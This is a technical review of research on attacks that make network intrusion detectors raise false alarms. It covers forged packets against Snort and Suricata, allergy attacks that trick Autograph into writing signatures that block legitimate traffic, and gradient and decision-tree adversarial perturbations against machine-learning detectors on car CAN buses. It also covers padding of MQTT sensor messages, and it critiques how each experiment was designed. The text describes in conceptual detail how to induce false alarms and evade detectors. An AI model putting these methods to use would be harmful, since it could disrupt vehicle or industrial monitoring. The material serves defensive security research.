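In Snort 3, the current version, whoever writes a rule still chooses whether it matches only packets in an established TCP connection, only packets outside one, or both, according to Snort's *flow* documentation. Cisco still warns in *State-Related TCP Exploits*, part of the documentation for its Snort-based products, that each packet from Stick or Snot will trigger its matching rule if the rule doesn't check for an established connection. Snort can also report all TCP traffic outside established connections, but Cisco advises against this in normal use because the reports would quickly overload the system.

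Snort 2, the older version, can treat a connection as established even if it hasn't seen the full handshake. An option to require the handshake is off by default, according to Snort's *README.stream5*. Cisco's *TCP Stream Preprocessing Options* recommends turning it on to prevent attackers from generating false positives with packets outside a connection. An operator may still have good reasons to accept some exposure to squealing, because leaving the option off improves performance, protects against floods of connection requests, and lets the detector work where it sees only part of the traffic.

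Suricata, another free detector, offers similar choices for each rule. Suricata's *Flow Keywords* explains that a TCP connection counts as established after the handshake, and a UDP exchange after both sides have sent traffic. A single forged UDP packet therefore can't trigger a rule that requires an established exchange. This makes spoofing over UDP harder but still possible, because a server may reply to the forged packet, and the exchange would then count as established even though the impersonated machine had sent nothing.

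### Allergy attacks

Some systems generate their own signatures, usually to stop worms, which are programs that spread between machines too quickly for people to respond. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker could make such a system block legitimate traffic. Unlike squealing, which makes a detector flag the attacker's own packets, an allergy attack makes it flag other people's unaltered packets. It therefore raises f, the false-positive rate on unaltered traffic, and a test that counted only the attacker's packets would miss the damage.

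Chung and Mok tested Autograph, a research system that monitors traffic at the edge of a network. Autograph first identifies scanners, which are machines that make many failed connection attempts. It then collects the traffic they send over successful connections, divides it into blocks of bytes, and turns the most common blocks into signatures. Chung and Mok made two machines behave like scanners and then send pieces of an ordinary request for a web page. Autograph treated the pieces as parts of a worm and generated signatures that matched the real request.

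They tried this with requests for three university web pages. For each page, at least eight of ten rounds produced one or more signatures, provided the pieces were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block. The test was demanding because they had already put the blocks from all three requests on a list that Autograph was not allowed to use. But they ran it on recorded traffic that contained only their attack and the network's replies, so they showed that Autograph would write the signatures but did not take a working website offline. The signatures mostly affected Internet Explorer, though many would have blocked all of that browser's web requests.

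An obvious defence is to compare each new signature with a sample of normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok point out that an attacker can get around this by targeting traffic that doesn't exist yet, such as a news page whose address will contain next week's date. The signature matches nothing in the sample, so it passes the check and blocks the page once the page is published. Chung and Mok (2007) later devised two advanced attacks that this check can't stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

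Chung and Mok blame systems that turn strings into signatures without working out what those strings contribute to an attack. Reliable detection alone doesn't solve this. TaintCheck, another research system, reacts only when an input starts to take control of a program, but an attacker could put bytes from a legitimate request into a real exploit. Vigilante, a third system, replays the attack in isolation to find which properties of the input let it take control, and its filters block only input with those properties. Chung and Mok thought it should therefore resist allergy attacks, but they didn't test it. On a vulnerable system, legitimate traffic can stay blocked after the attack ends, until someone removes every bad signature.

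## Laboratory experiments on vehicle networks

A learned detector has no written pattern to copy, so the attacker has to find a change that makes the detector classify a harmless message as malicious. Two research teams have tried this with detectors for the networks inside cars. In a 2024 experiment, one detector flagged 89% of the altered harmless frames, but in a 2026 experiment with the same types of detector, none flagged more than 1.8%.

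### The CAN bus

The engine, brakes, instrument panel and many other parts of a modern car each have a small computer called an electronic control unit. The units communicate over the Controller Area Network (CAN), a bus on which all units share the same wires and receive every frame. Engineers designed CAN in the 1980s for reliable real-time communication and assumed that outsiders couldn't reach it.

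A CAN frame begins with an identifier, a number that the other units use to recognize what kind of information follows, such as engine speed. The identifier also sets the frame's priority, because the frame with the lower number goes first when two units transmit at once. A length code and up to eight data bytes follow, each byte with a value from 0 to 255. The remaining fields detect transmission errors, confirm receipt and mark the end of the frame.

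No field in a frame proves who sent it. An attacker who controls one unit can therefore send frames under another unit's identifier, and the car's other units will treat them as genuine. The attacker needs access to the bus, but not necessarily physical access to the car. *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Aloraini and Javed, 2024) cites remote break-ins to a Jeep Cherokee, a Tesla and a BMW.

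Because CAN has no way to verify who sent a frame, researchers have proposed detectors that monitor the bus for suspicious frames. The detectors in both experiments classify each frame individually, without using its arrival time or the frames before it.

### How an attacker calculates the change

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest of the methods that both teams used, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It relies on the model's loss J, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for an input x with the true label y. The gradient of J shows, for each data byte, whether raising or lowering the byte would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the direction and moves every byte by the same amount, ε:

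x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the numbers that training has fitted, and the sign function returns +1, −1 or 0.

Suppose a detector reads three data bytes and calculates z = 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ − 44. It converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and raises an alert above 0.5. A harmless frame contains the bytes 100, 40 and 200, so z is −2 and the score is 0.12. The frame is harmless, so the loss rises with the score. The attacker should raise the first and third bytes and lower the second:

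- With ε = 1, the bytes become 101, 39 and 201. The score rises to 0.20 and the frame still passes.
- With ε = 5, they become 105, 35 and 205. The score is 0.73 and the detector raises an alert.

None of the three changes would be enough alone, but together they raise z by 0.6ε. The 2014 paper attributes the weakness of neural networks to this kind of accumulation, arguing that they behave too much like simple weighted sums. An attacker can accumulate tiny changes over thousands of pixels in an image, but over at most eight bytes in a CAN frame.

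The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping every byte within ε of its original value. In the example, it would end up where FGSM did because the best direction never changes, but in a neural network the direction can change between steps. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that FGSM's designers wanted speed rather than the smallest possible change, and that the iterative version had produced better results. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like BIM but usually starts from a random point within the limit. With enough steps, BIM and PGD should do at least about as well as FGSM.

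These gradient methods don't work directly on decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the frame, such as whether the fifth byte is below 10, until it reaches a verdict. A tiny change to a byte either crosses one of these thresholds or has no effect, so there is no slope to follow. The same is true of the three detectors in these experiments that combine many trees. Random forests and extra trees pool the verdicts of randomised trees, while XGBoost builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An attacker can instead calculate the change on a neural network and hope that it also works on the trees.

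The alternative is an attack designed for decision trees, which uses the tree's tests directly. Suppose a harmless frame has 12 in its fifth byte, and the last test applied to it is whether that byte is below 10. The attack goes back to this test, finds that the other branch leads to an attack label, and lowers the byte to 9. If the other branch doesn't lead to the required label, the attack goes further up the tree and may have to change several bytes.

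### The Car Hacking experiment

Aloraini and Javed used Car Hacking, a public dataset of frames that other researchers recorded from a real car. It contains normal traffic and four attacks: a flood of high-priority frames, a stream of random frames (fuzzing), forged frames that falsify the gear display, and forged frames that falsify the engine-speed display. Aloraini and Javed trained five detectors on 70% of the 16,569,475 frames. Each detector received a frame's identifier, length and eight data bytes, and classified the frame as normal or as one of the four attacks.

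The detectors were almost perfect on the remaining 30%. The neural network raised 243 false alarms on 4,272,006 harmless frames, and the four tree-based detectors together raised one.

They then took all 14,237,958 harmless frames, including the ones from the training data, and altered them with each of the four methods. The attacker in this test knows everything about the detectors. The identifier and length stayed the same, because control units respond only to certain identifiers. The team ran every method at two settings, 1 and 5, which for the gradient methods limit how far each data byte can move. These are the induced false-alarm rates at the higher setting:

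| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 68% | 50% | 17% | 89% |
| Extra trees | 64% | 36% | 0.8% | 75% |
| Random forest | 66% | 52% | 8% | 61% |
| XGBoost | 49% | 39% | 3% | 0.9% |
| Neural network | 39% | 25% | 8% | 26% |

The clean false-positive rates were so low that the alterations must have caused nearly all of these alarms. Even at the lower setting, FGSM made the random forest flag 55% of the frames and XGBoost 46%. The neural network flagged only 2%, but this still came to 298,765 false alarms, and its F1 score was 99%.

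It is less clear whether the attack worked because of the attacker's calculations. FGSM, the crudest gradient method, beat BIM, and BIM beat PGD, for every detector at both settings, the reverse of what the methods' designs would suggest. Aloraini and Javed attribute this to FGSM and BIM making more noticeable changes. If they are right, the size of the changes mattered more than their direction, and random changes of the same size might have set off nearly as many alarms. The paper doesn't report a control with random noise, which would have settled this.

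The results for the tree-based detectors support the same conclusion. A trained XGBoost model consists of thresholds, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient to follow, although Aloraini and Javed suggest that gradient attacks work on it because its training involves gradient descent. Their description suggests that each method produced one set of altered frames, which all five detectors then classified. If so, the FGSM changes came from a neural network, and they fooled all four tree-based detectors more often than the network itself.

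One possible reason is that these detectors had learnt to classify only a very narrow range of traffic as normal. In a car, some data bytes rarely change. If a byte is always 0 in normal frames with a certain identifier, then the only frames in the training data with a 5 in that position may be the random ones from the fuzzing attack. The detector would then classify any change to that byte as fuzzing. Aloraini and Javed did find that the detectors mostly misclassified altered frames as fuzzing or spoofing, though they attribute this to how similar those attacks are to normal traffic.

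The two highest rates, 89% and 75%, come from the tree attack, and they may depend on larger changes than one would expect from the settings. Both vehicle studies used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library. Its notebook *ART decision tree classifier attack* explains that the tree attack has no limit on the size of a change. Its offset sets how far past the threshold the new value should land. In the earlier example, an offset of 1 would lower the fifth byte to 9 whether it started at 12 or at 200. Aloraini and Javed call the setting epsilon for all four methods and don't say how they applied it to the tree attack. The results don't settle whether they used it as an offset. For extra trees the rate was 75% at both settings, as one would expect if the setting were only an offset, but for the single decision tree it rose from 43% to 89%.

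Some of the altered frames may also be impossible to send. A data byte has to be a whole number, and the paper doesn't mention rounding. This should matter little for FGSM, which changed bytes by exactly 1 or 5, but BIM and PGD used steps of 0.1. The team's rules also allowed changes in all eight data byte positions, and the paper doesn't mention excluding the positions that a shorter frame leaves empty.

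### The ROAD experiment

Hossain and Moriano repeated the test with the same five types of detector on ROAD, a dataset of more than three and a half hours of traffic from a car running on rollers. Its attacks are harder to detect than a flood of frames. The attacks they used include fuzzing and forged frames that show the maximum speed or coolant temperature, or switch the reversing lights on or off. Their detectors received only the eight data bytes, without the identifier or length, and classified each frame as harmless or malicious. They calculated FGSM, BIM and PGD changes on a neural network, reused the altered frames against the tree-based detectors, and rounded every byte to a whole number. They didn't use the tree attack.

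The researchers altered both harmless and malicious frames, so their results allow a comparison of false-alarm and evasion attacks on the same detectors. In the test where the attack switched the reversing lights on, PGD with a limit of 5 made the decision tree flag 1.4% of harmless frames and raised the share of malicious frames it missed from 1.8% to 95%. Random forest and XGBoost also missed more than 90% of the altered malicious frames, while extra trees missed 50%. In the lights-off test, all four tree-based detectors missed at least 95%, but they had already missed about 43% before the frames were altered.

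The neural network in the coolant test had the highest induced false-alarm rate in the study, 1.8%. This is also the clearest case of an attack causing false alarms, because the network raised none on the unaltered harmless frames and 746 under PGD. However, it missed every malicious frame with or without the attack, so its 100% missed-attack rate does not show whether the attack helped malicious frames evade detection.

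Hossain and Moriano conclude that the neural network resists false alarms best, but some of its apparent resistance probably comes from flagging less traffic overall. On unaltered test data, it raised the fewest false alarms, 384 against 929 to 966 for the other detectors, but it also missed 25% of the attacks, while the others missed about 11%.

Several other results are hard to interpret. In the speedometer test, the decision tree raised exactly 1,002 false alarms under both FGSM and BIM, whether the limit was 1 or 5. The same thing happens in most of the other tests. Making the change five times larger should have some effect on a detector built from thresholds, so FGSM and BIM may have altered very few frames. This can happen when a neural network is so confident that its gradient rounds to zero, because the sign function then returns 0 and the byte doesn't change.

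PGD altered the frames, but not always to the attacker's advantage. In the speedometer test, the extra trees classifier raised 1,026 false alarms on unaltered frames and 165 under PGD with a limit of 1. The altered set was smaller, but the difference in size was much too small to explain the drop.

The error counts also don't match the reported Matthews coefficients. In the lights-on test under FGSM, extra trees raised 1,653 false alarms at a limit of 1 and 1,809 at a limit of 5, and missed 273 attacks both times. Those counts imply coefficients above 0.9, but the paper reports 0.851 and 0.263. Hossain and Moriano counted the errors on harmless and malicious frames separately, but calculated the coefficient on a test set containing both. A value of 0.263 means the mixed test produced far more errors than the separate ones. The paper doesn't show whether the extra errors were missed attacks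 or false alarms, so the low induced rates are less certain than they look.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms on a CAN bus. The Car Hacking recordings contain roughly 2,000 frames per second. At that speed, the decision tree in the ROAD study, which flagged 0.2% of harmless test frames without any attack, would raise about four false alarms a second. A car could not respond to each one, so it would have to wait for a cluster of alarms, and an attacker would then need to produce a cluster.

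### Why the results disagree

The two experiments differ in at least six ways that could affect the induced rate:

| | Aloraini and Javed | Hossain and Moriano |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of the data | 14% | 3.2% |
| Fuzzing frames as a share of the data | 3.0% | 0.07% |
| Inputs | Identifier, length, data bytes | Data bytes only |
| Possible verdicts | Normal or one of four attacks | Harmless or malicious |
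| Tree attack | Yes | No |
| Rounding to whole bytes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Highest induced rate | 89% | 1.8% |

The missing tree attack explains only a small part of the gap. Without that attack, the highest rate in the Car Hacking experiment would still be 68%, from FGSM. In the ROAD experiment, FGSM's rate never exceeded 0.6%.

Transfer from one model to another doesn't explain much either. It is unreliable, as the drop in extra trees' false alarms shows. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* also found that changes calculated on one detector to hide an attack sometimes made another detector more likely to catch it. But Hossain and Moriano's transferred changes made the decision tree miss 95% of malicious frames. And if Aloraini and Javed did use one set of altered frames per method, their gradient attacks on trees relied on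 transfer too.

The datasets are a more likely cause. Car Hacking contains nearly half a million fuzzing frames, which could train a detector to treat any unfamiliar combination of bytes as an attack. The ROAD data contain only 1,061, and most of their malicious frames are forgeries with particular values. A detector can learn to recognise those values and pass everything else. Small changes would then easily move a malicious frame away from those values, but would rarely move a harmless frame onto them. This would explain both the low false-alarm rates and the high missed-attack rates. It also fits one of Ahsan and Liu's reasons for expecting evasion to be easier, which is that harmless traffic is varied.

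The choice of inputs could widen the gap. A detector that receives the identifier can learn what is normal for each type of frame, so a value that is ordinary in a door-lock frame may look suspicious in an engine frame. Without the identifier, the detector has to accept any combination of bytes that is normal for some frame on the bus, so a small change is less likely to push a frame outside the accepted range.

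The number of labels probably matters less. With four attack labels, the attacker succeeds by triggering any of them, but a detector with a single "malicious" label has to detect the same attacks.

Neither team tested the effects of the dataset, the inputs or the number of verdicts. Running the same attacks on both datasets, with and without the identifier, would separate the effects of the dataset from those of the inputs. Until someone does this, the experiments are weak evidence for choosing one type of detector over another. Aloraini and Javed consider the neural network and XGBoost well suited to cars, while Hossain and Moriano prefer extra trees, which flagged 75% of altered harmless frames in the earlier study.

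### Is the altered frame still harmless?

Both teams altered frames labelled harmless while keeping their format valid, but a small numerical change doesn't always have a small effect on the car. According to *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, data bytes can carry signals, counters and checksums.

Suppose a control unit reports engine speed as a two-byte number in units of 0.25 rpm. Adding 1 to the lower byte changes the reading by 0.25 rpm, while adding 1 to the upper byte changes it by 64 rpm and adding 5 changes it by 320 rpm. In a byte that holds eight on-off switches, adding 1 flips at least one of them. If that switch controls the reversing lights, the altered frame has the same effect as one of the labelled attacks in ROAD, so a detector is right to flag it.

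If an attacker changes a signal without updating the frame's checksum, the receiving unit may discard the frame. The car then ignores the false value, but it also loses a genuine reading if the altered frame replaced the original.

Whether an alarm is false also depends on how the frame gets onto the bus. Aloraini and Javed's attacker prepares frames in advance and injects them, and Hossain and Moriano's attacker imitates legitimate control units. A frame that one unit sends under another's identifier is a forgery even if its contents are harmless, so a spoofing alert would be correct. The original unit also keeps transmitting, so the receivers get two conflicting versions of the same reading. The alarm is more clearly false if the attacker has taken over the unit that normally sends the frame and changes only bits that no other unit uses.

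Neither study separates such changes from those that affect the car, and neither sent the altered frames to real control units. The 89% is therefore the share of altered frames that a detector flagged. Nobody knows how many of those frames were still harmless, but replaying them to control units on a test bench would show this.

### Detecting altered frames

Another approach is to look for signs that someone has altered a frame. *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, presents Maverick, a defence that works alongside a tree-based detector. Maverick records the end point a frame reaches in each of the detector's 254 trees. Altered frames tend to reach unusual combinations of end points, even when the detector's final output looks ordinary. A neural network trained on the usual combinations gives a high score to any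 it can't reproduce well.

Maverick's average accuracy was at least 99.9% in tests on data from a 2019 Ford and a 2021 Genesis, with equal numbers of altered and unaltered frames. It took 74 microseconds per frame on the Ford data and 56 on the Genesis data, fast enough for a high-speed CAN bus, where a new frame can arrive every 112 microseconds.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani say Maverick should detect harmless frames that an attacker has altered to raise an alarm, and they warn that large numbers of these frames could affect the detector's availability. But they describe altering only attack frames, so their results don't show how well Maverick would recognise a false-alarm attack.

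Even if Maverick identified altered frames perfectly, it wouldn't cancel the alarm. It can attach its score to the security event sent to the manufacturer's security operations centre, where the score could help an analyst see that someone had tampered with the frame. An automatic response would still go ahead unless its designers had made it take the score into account. Maverick also wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unaltered frames in the Genesis data, which would be about nine a second on a fully loaded bus.

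## A packet-level experiment on industrial sensor traffic

Ahsan and Liu sent their altered messages from a computer acting as a factory sensor to a working server, whereas neither vehicle study sent its altered frames to a real control unit. The server accepted the messages, and four published detectors then flagged between 80% and 100% of them as attacks. Ahsan and Liu call this an "FPR manipulation attack", after the false-positive rate, and attribute the false alarms to blank characters they added to the messages. The experiment is good evidence that valid packets carrying ordinary readings can set off these detectors, but weaker evidence that the blank characters were the cause.

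### How a sensor publishes a reading

The messages used MQTT (Message Queuing Telemetry Transport), a protocol for devices with little processing power and bandwidth. MQTT devices communicate through a server. A sensor publishes each reading under a topic, a text label that might name the building, the floor and the sensor, and the server sends a copy to every device subscribed to that topic. MQTT usually runs over TCP, so the sensor completes a handshake with the server and logs in before publishing.

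The server also checks which topics each device may use. Operators often write these permissions with a wildcard, for example to cover every sensor on one floor. Ahsan and Liu assume such a wildcard, which lets an attacker publish under topic names that the operator never listed.

The attacker works from a captured sensor with a genuine login, so connection tracking, which stopped most of the forged packets in the Snort tests, does not help the defender. Unlike the attackers in the vehicle studies, who calculated a perturbation from a model, this one makes the same kind of simple change to every message, without knowing the detector or using its verdicts. The researchers knew more than their attacker would, because they had the dataset behind all four detectors and knew that none of its attacks used MQTT.

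### Padding a message

Suppose a temperature reading is 20 bytes long. If the attacker adds 200 blank characters after it, a program that ignores trailing blanks still reads the same temperature, but the message is now 220 bytes long. Learned detectors typically discard a message's text and keep its length, so their input changes a lot even though a person would see no difference.

The extra length appears in both the MQTT and the TCP measurements. It also changes the sequence number of the next packet and the checksum, a number the sender calculates from the packet's contents so the receiver can detect transmission errors. The sender's software calculates all these values as it would for any message, so they stay consistent with each other.

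Ahsan and Liu also added a few blanks to some of the topic names. Because topics are categories, software usually gives each topic in the training data its own yes-or-no column. A topic name that wasn't in the training data, such as a familiar one with an extra blank, gets "no" in every column, as if there were no topic.

Padding a topic name is more likely to cause harm than padding a reading. The MQTT standard requires servers to compare topic names character by character, so a name with an extra blank is a different topic. A control program subscribed to a whole floor will still receive the message, but one subscribed to the sensor's exact topic won't. If the altered message replaces the ordinary one, that program loses a reading. The testbed that Ahsan and Liu describe had a client and a server but no program that used the readings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the padding would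 have affected one.

### What the detectors reported

The client and the server both ran Mosquitto, a free MQTT program, over an unencrypted connection. Ahsan and Liu captured 167,121 packets, including 83,016 altered publishing messages. They converted the packets to the 61 features of Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset from an industrial testbed with fourteen types of attack, and ran the detectors on the result. Their own testbed had no filtering tool between the client and the server, so it is only an assumption that such a tool would let the padded messages through.

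All four detectors are neural networks that other researchers had trained on Edge-IIoTset and published. Each had classified the dataset's original MQTT publishing messages perfectly. Ahsan and Liu left out other public detectors that did worse on those messages. They also requested the detectors described in 15 other papers but got no reply. The four detectors are similar, as their names suggest, and were trained on the same data, so testing them is closer to repeating one test than to running four independent ones.

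| Detector | Induced rate | Attack types reported, as a share of all altered messages | Mean confidence | Alarms with confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCNNBiLSTM | 80.19% | File upload 80% | 0.98 | 95% |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | 100% | Password attack 55%, vulnerability scan 42%, cross-site scripting 3% | 0.65 | 8% |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | 100% | File upload 84%, cross-site scripting 9%, web-request flood 7% | 0.97 | 91% |
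| Hybrid CNN-LSTM | 100% | Vulnerability scan 99% | 0.95 | 94% |

Ahsan and Liu's counts show that only two of the detectors mostly reported file uploads, although they say in their summary that all of them did. CNN-LSTM-GRU reported a file upload once in 83,016 messages.

One detector labels a harmless message as a malicious file upload and another labels the same message as a vulnerability scan, a disagreement that would matter to an analyst. No attack in the training data used MQTT, so an analyst who knew this could reasonably distrust any of these labels on an MQTT packet. A program that blocks the sender of anything labelled an attack would not check the protocol first unless someone had programmed it to.

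Confidence here is the highest of the probabilities that the detector assigns to its fifteen classes (harmless and the fourteen attacks). Three of the detectors usually gave their false alarms very high confidence, so ignoring alerts with a confidence below 0.9 would remove few of them. It would remove 92% of CNN-LSTM-GRU's false alarms, along with any real attacks that the detector labeled with a confidence below 0.9. A confidence of 0.65 may mean that the detector split most of the probability between two attacks, such as a password attack and a vulnerability scan, rather than that it nearly classified the message as harmless.

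### Why padding might work

Ahsan and Liu had reason to expect the attack to fail. About 20% of the harmless packets in Edge-IIoTset are MQTT, and none of the attack packets are, so a detector can learn that MQTT traffic is always safe. They found that on the original messages, the score for the correct class, before conversion to probabilities, exceeded the next-highest score by about 120 to 124, which amounts to near-certainty. A gap that large normally suggests that a small change to the input won't alter the verdict.

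By two measures, however, padding made the messages less like ordinary MQTT traffic than real attacks were. On average, the padded messages lay 22.0 units from the original MQTT messages in feature space, while the five attack types that the detectors reported lay only 3.9 to 4.3 units away. On the second measure, which allows for features that vary together, the padded messages were also about five times as far away as the attacks. The detectors had no similar examples to learn from, and a neural network can be confident and wrong about inputs this far from its training data.

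In the usual adversarial example, a tiny, carefully aimed change moves the input across a nearby boundary. This result looks more like the Car Hacking ones, where the detectors may have learnt too narrow a definition of normal traffic. The MQTT messages in Edge-IIoTset varied little. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, an audit of the dataset, found only one named topic in the two files that most researchers use, and it belonged to a temperature and humidity sensor. Harmless traffic as a whole may be varied, as Ahsan and Liu say, but that doesn't protect one kind of message from false alarms if all the examples of that kind look alike.

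Ahsan and Liu also argue that the padded messages resemble attacks, but their evidence is mixed. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction, was 0.40 between padded and original MQTT messages and at most 0.08 between padded messages and any of the five attack types. One two-dimensional map of DCNNBiLSTM's internal values shows the padded messages partly overlapping with file-upload attacks and the original messages well apart from them. But another map, drawn with a different measure of distance, shows the original messages overlapping with those attacks too, even though the detector had classified every original message correctly. Overlap on such a map therefore doesn't establish that the detector confuses two groups.

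The most direct evidence comes from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a classification. In DCNNBiLSTM, message length contributed most to the false alarms, and long messages pushed the classification towards an attack, as expected if padding caused the alarms. The TCP checksum also contributed, but this is harder to interpret because the checksum depends on the whole packet, including the sequence number and the addresses. It therefore differs even between two unpadded messages with the same reading.

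Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, warn against using checksums because their calculation includes the source and destination addresses. A checksum can therefore reveal which machines are communicating, and a detector may learn to recognise the machines instead of the attack. They raise the same concern about sequence and acknowledgement numbers, which can identify a session. All four of Ahsan and Liu's detectors used all three features.

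### Padding, a new network or a quirk in the data

The padded messages differed from the training data in more than their padding. They came from different computers with different addresses and probably different software, and they had different topics. The server's access rule allowed only topics under a particular building and floor, while the one topic that Galal found in the training files has no such levels. Even an unpadded message from the testbed would therefore have had a topic that wasn't in the training data. The paper's appendix doesn't report any unpadded testbed messages either, so the induced rates have no baseline.

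A change of network can cause many false alarms by itself. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small detectors on Edge-IIoTset and ran them without retraining on unaltered traffic from two other networks. Their results imply that the detectors flagged about 0.7% of harmless packets on Edge-IIoTset itself and 34% to 56% on the first new network, whose dataset also recorded individual packets. The implied rate on the second was 98% to 99%, but this comparison is less fair because that dataset recorded flows and lacked some of the features.

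Those detectors used only 16 features, mainly broad categories of port number, and did not use message length or the checksum. Their false-alarm rates therefore can't be subtracted from Ahsan and Liu's, but they do show that a detector can perform almost perfectly on Edge-IIoTset and still flag a third or more of the harmless traffic elsewhere.

Galal identified another possible cause in how the dataset records empty fields. For example, a packet without MQTT content has no topic, so Edge-IIoTset records a zero. The dataset's creators processed harmless and attack traffic separately, and in four columns the zero is written "0" for harmless packets and "0.0" for attacks. Researchers who follow the dataset's instructions treat these columns as categories, which turns the two spellings into separate features. A detector can then find every attack by how the zero is written, without learning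 anything else about attacks.

Three of the four columns are MQTT fields, and three of Ahsan and Liu's detectors used all of them. Two of those fields are normally empty in a publishing message because they belong to the messages that set up a connection. Ahsan and Liu had to fill them with some value when they converted their capture. They kept the data types identical to those in Edge-IIoTset, but Edge-IIoTset has two spellings for an empty field, and the paper doesn't say which one they used. If they used the spelling found in attacks, the detectors could have flagged the messages with or without padding.

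The detectors' test scores are consistent with this kind of shortcut. Before the attack, DCNNBiLSTM identified only 14% of password attacks as that type, but it confused harmless traffic with attacks 0% of the time, to the nearest percent. That combination would be odd unless something other than the attacks' behaviour distinguished them from harmless traffic. Galal tried six types of model on the larger of the two files, and all reached 100% accuracy under the standard instructions. With the spelling corrected, the best reached 97% and the worst 52%.

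Other evidence suggests that the spelling isn't the whole explanation. The SHAP analysis of DCNNBiLSTM points to message length and the checksum, and Ahsan and Liu don't name either spelling among the influential features. The Hybrid CNN-LSTM detector used no MQTT fields at all and still flagged every message. DCNNBiLSTM let through 16,446 of the padded messages, about a fifth, although all the padded messages came from the same testbed and presumably went through the same conversion. Something that varied between messages must therefore have affected that detector's verdicts, and the amount of padding is an obvious candidate. Reporting the alarm rate separately for lightly and heavily padded messages would have helped check this without new data.

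For the other three detectors, a rate of 100% does not show whether the padding had any effect. Any amount of padding could be enough, or the new network could have been enough without it.

Defenders should care which explanation is right, even though an attacker may not. If a change of network caused most of the alarms, the detector would also have flagged ordinary traffic on that network. Its owners would have noticed within hours and either retrained it on local traffic or stopped using it. The attack matters in practice only if it works on a detector already trained on normal traffic from the network it protects, and Ahsan and Liu didn't test one. Training only on local traffic might even make such a detector more sensitive to padding, if the local sensors always send messages of the same length.

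The results also apply only to unencrypted MQTT. Ahsan and Liu left out encrypted connections because encryption changes the packet structure and hides features that the detectors need. Testing unencrypted traffic is still fairly realistic, since Galal notes that MQTT doesn't encrypt by default in typical farm installations. With encryption, a detector on the network could no longer read the topic or the MQTT length, but padding would normally still make the encrypted packet longer. Hybrid CNN-LSTM's result suggests that TCP features may be enough to cause a false alarm, but encryption would change some of those too.

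### Retraining on altered messages

Adversarial training retrains a detector on data that includes altered examples with their correct labels. Researchers defending against evasion add disguised attacks labelled as attacks, whereas Ahsan and Liu added padded messages labelled as harmless. They tried 5, 10 and 25 padded messages for every 100 originals (4,151, 8,302 and 20,754 in total) and kept a fifth of the data for testing. They report that the retrained detectors classified the padded messages as harmless, even with the smallest number of examples.

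This test was fairly easy because the training and test messages came from the same run on the same two machines. Kostas and colleagues showed on another dataset that features identifying a session usually worked well when the training and test data contained packets from the same sessions, but much less well on sessions that weren't in the training data.

The retrained detectors could also have passed by treating every MQTT packet as harmless. No attack in Edge-IIoTset uses MQTT, so a detector that did this would get a perfect score on both the original and the padded messages, but it would miss any real attack over MQTT. The scores can't show whether the retrained detectors have this flaw.

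Ahsan and Liu ran a harder test on three of the retrained detectors. They made up new topics from pieces of real ones and sent padded messages to two public MQTT servers. DCNNBiLSTM and SF-CNN-LSTM classified all of these messages as harmless. CNN-LSTM-GRU classified only 34.7% as harmless, so it still raised false alarms on almost two-thirds.

### The cost of retraining

Retraining also changed how the detectors labelled real attacks. Ahsan and Liu studied DCNNBiLSTM most closely, and the version with 10 padded messages per 100 originals had the smallest overall changes. The table gives its recall, the share of packets of each type that it labelled as that type:

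| Type of traffic | Test packets | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 272,800 | 100% | 100% |
| SQL injection | 10,165 | 92% | 19% |
| Password attack | 9,987 | 14% | 89% |
| File upload | 7,361 | 46% | 37% |
| Port scan | 3,995 | 51% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 3,013 | 31% | 26% |
| Fingerprinting | 171 | 48% | 65% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. Harmless packets make up 71% of the test set and their recall didn't change, while port scans make up 1%. Misclassifying half of the port scans therefore lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. SQL injection is a larger class, and its drop in recall alone would have lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, but the gain on password attacks almost exactly offset this. Giving every class equal weight wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Mean recall across all fifteen classes would have fallen by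 about three points, because the gain on password attacks would still have offset the loss on SQL injection.

These falls in recall came from the retrained detector confusing one type of attack with another. Every one of the mislabelled packets would still have raised an alert, and the share of attacks detected, D, stayed at about 100%. The detector labelled the port scans as a TCP flood, an attempt to overwhelm a machine with connections, as it had already done with about half of them before retraining. It labelled most SQL injections as password attacks, whereas before retraining it had labelled most password attacks as SQL injections. Across those two classes, it labelled 53% of the packets correctly before retraining and 54% after.

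The detector still raises an alert, but with the wrong label. This can be serious, because a port scan often comes before a break-in and calls for a different response from a flood. But treating the fall in port-scan recall as a fall in detection would overestimate the damage.

The padded messages may not have caused these changes. A neural network starts its training from random values, so two attacks with almost identical features can swap labels from one training run to the next. CNN-LSTM-GRU had a similar swap in the opposite direction. With 25 padded messages per 100 originals, its recall fell from 80% to 36% on password attacks and rose from 58% to 99% on SQL injection.

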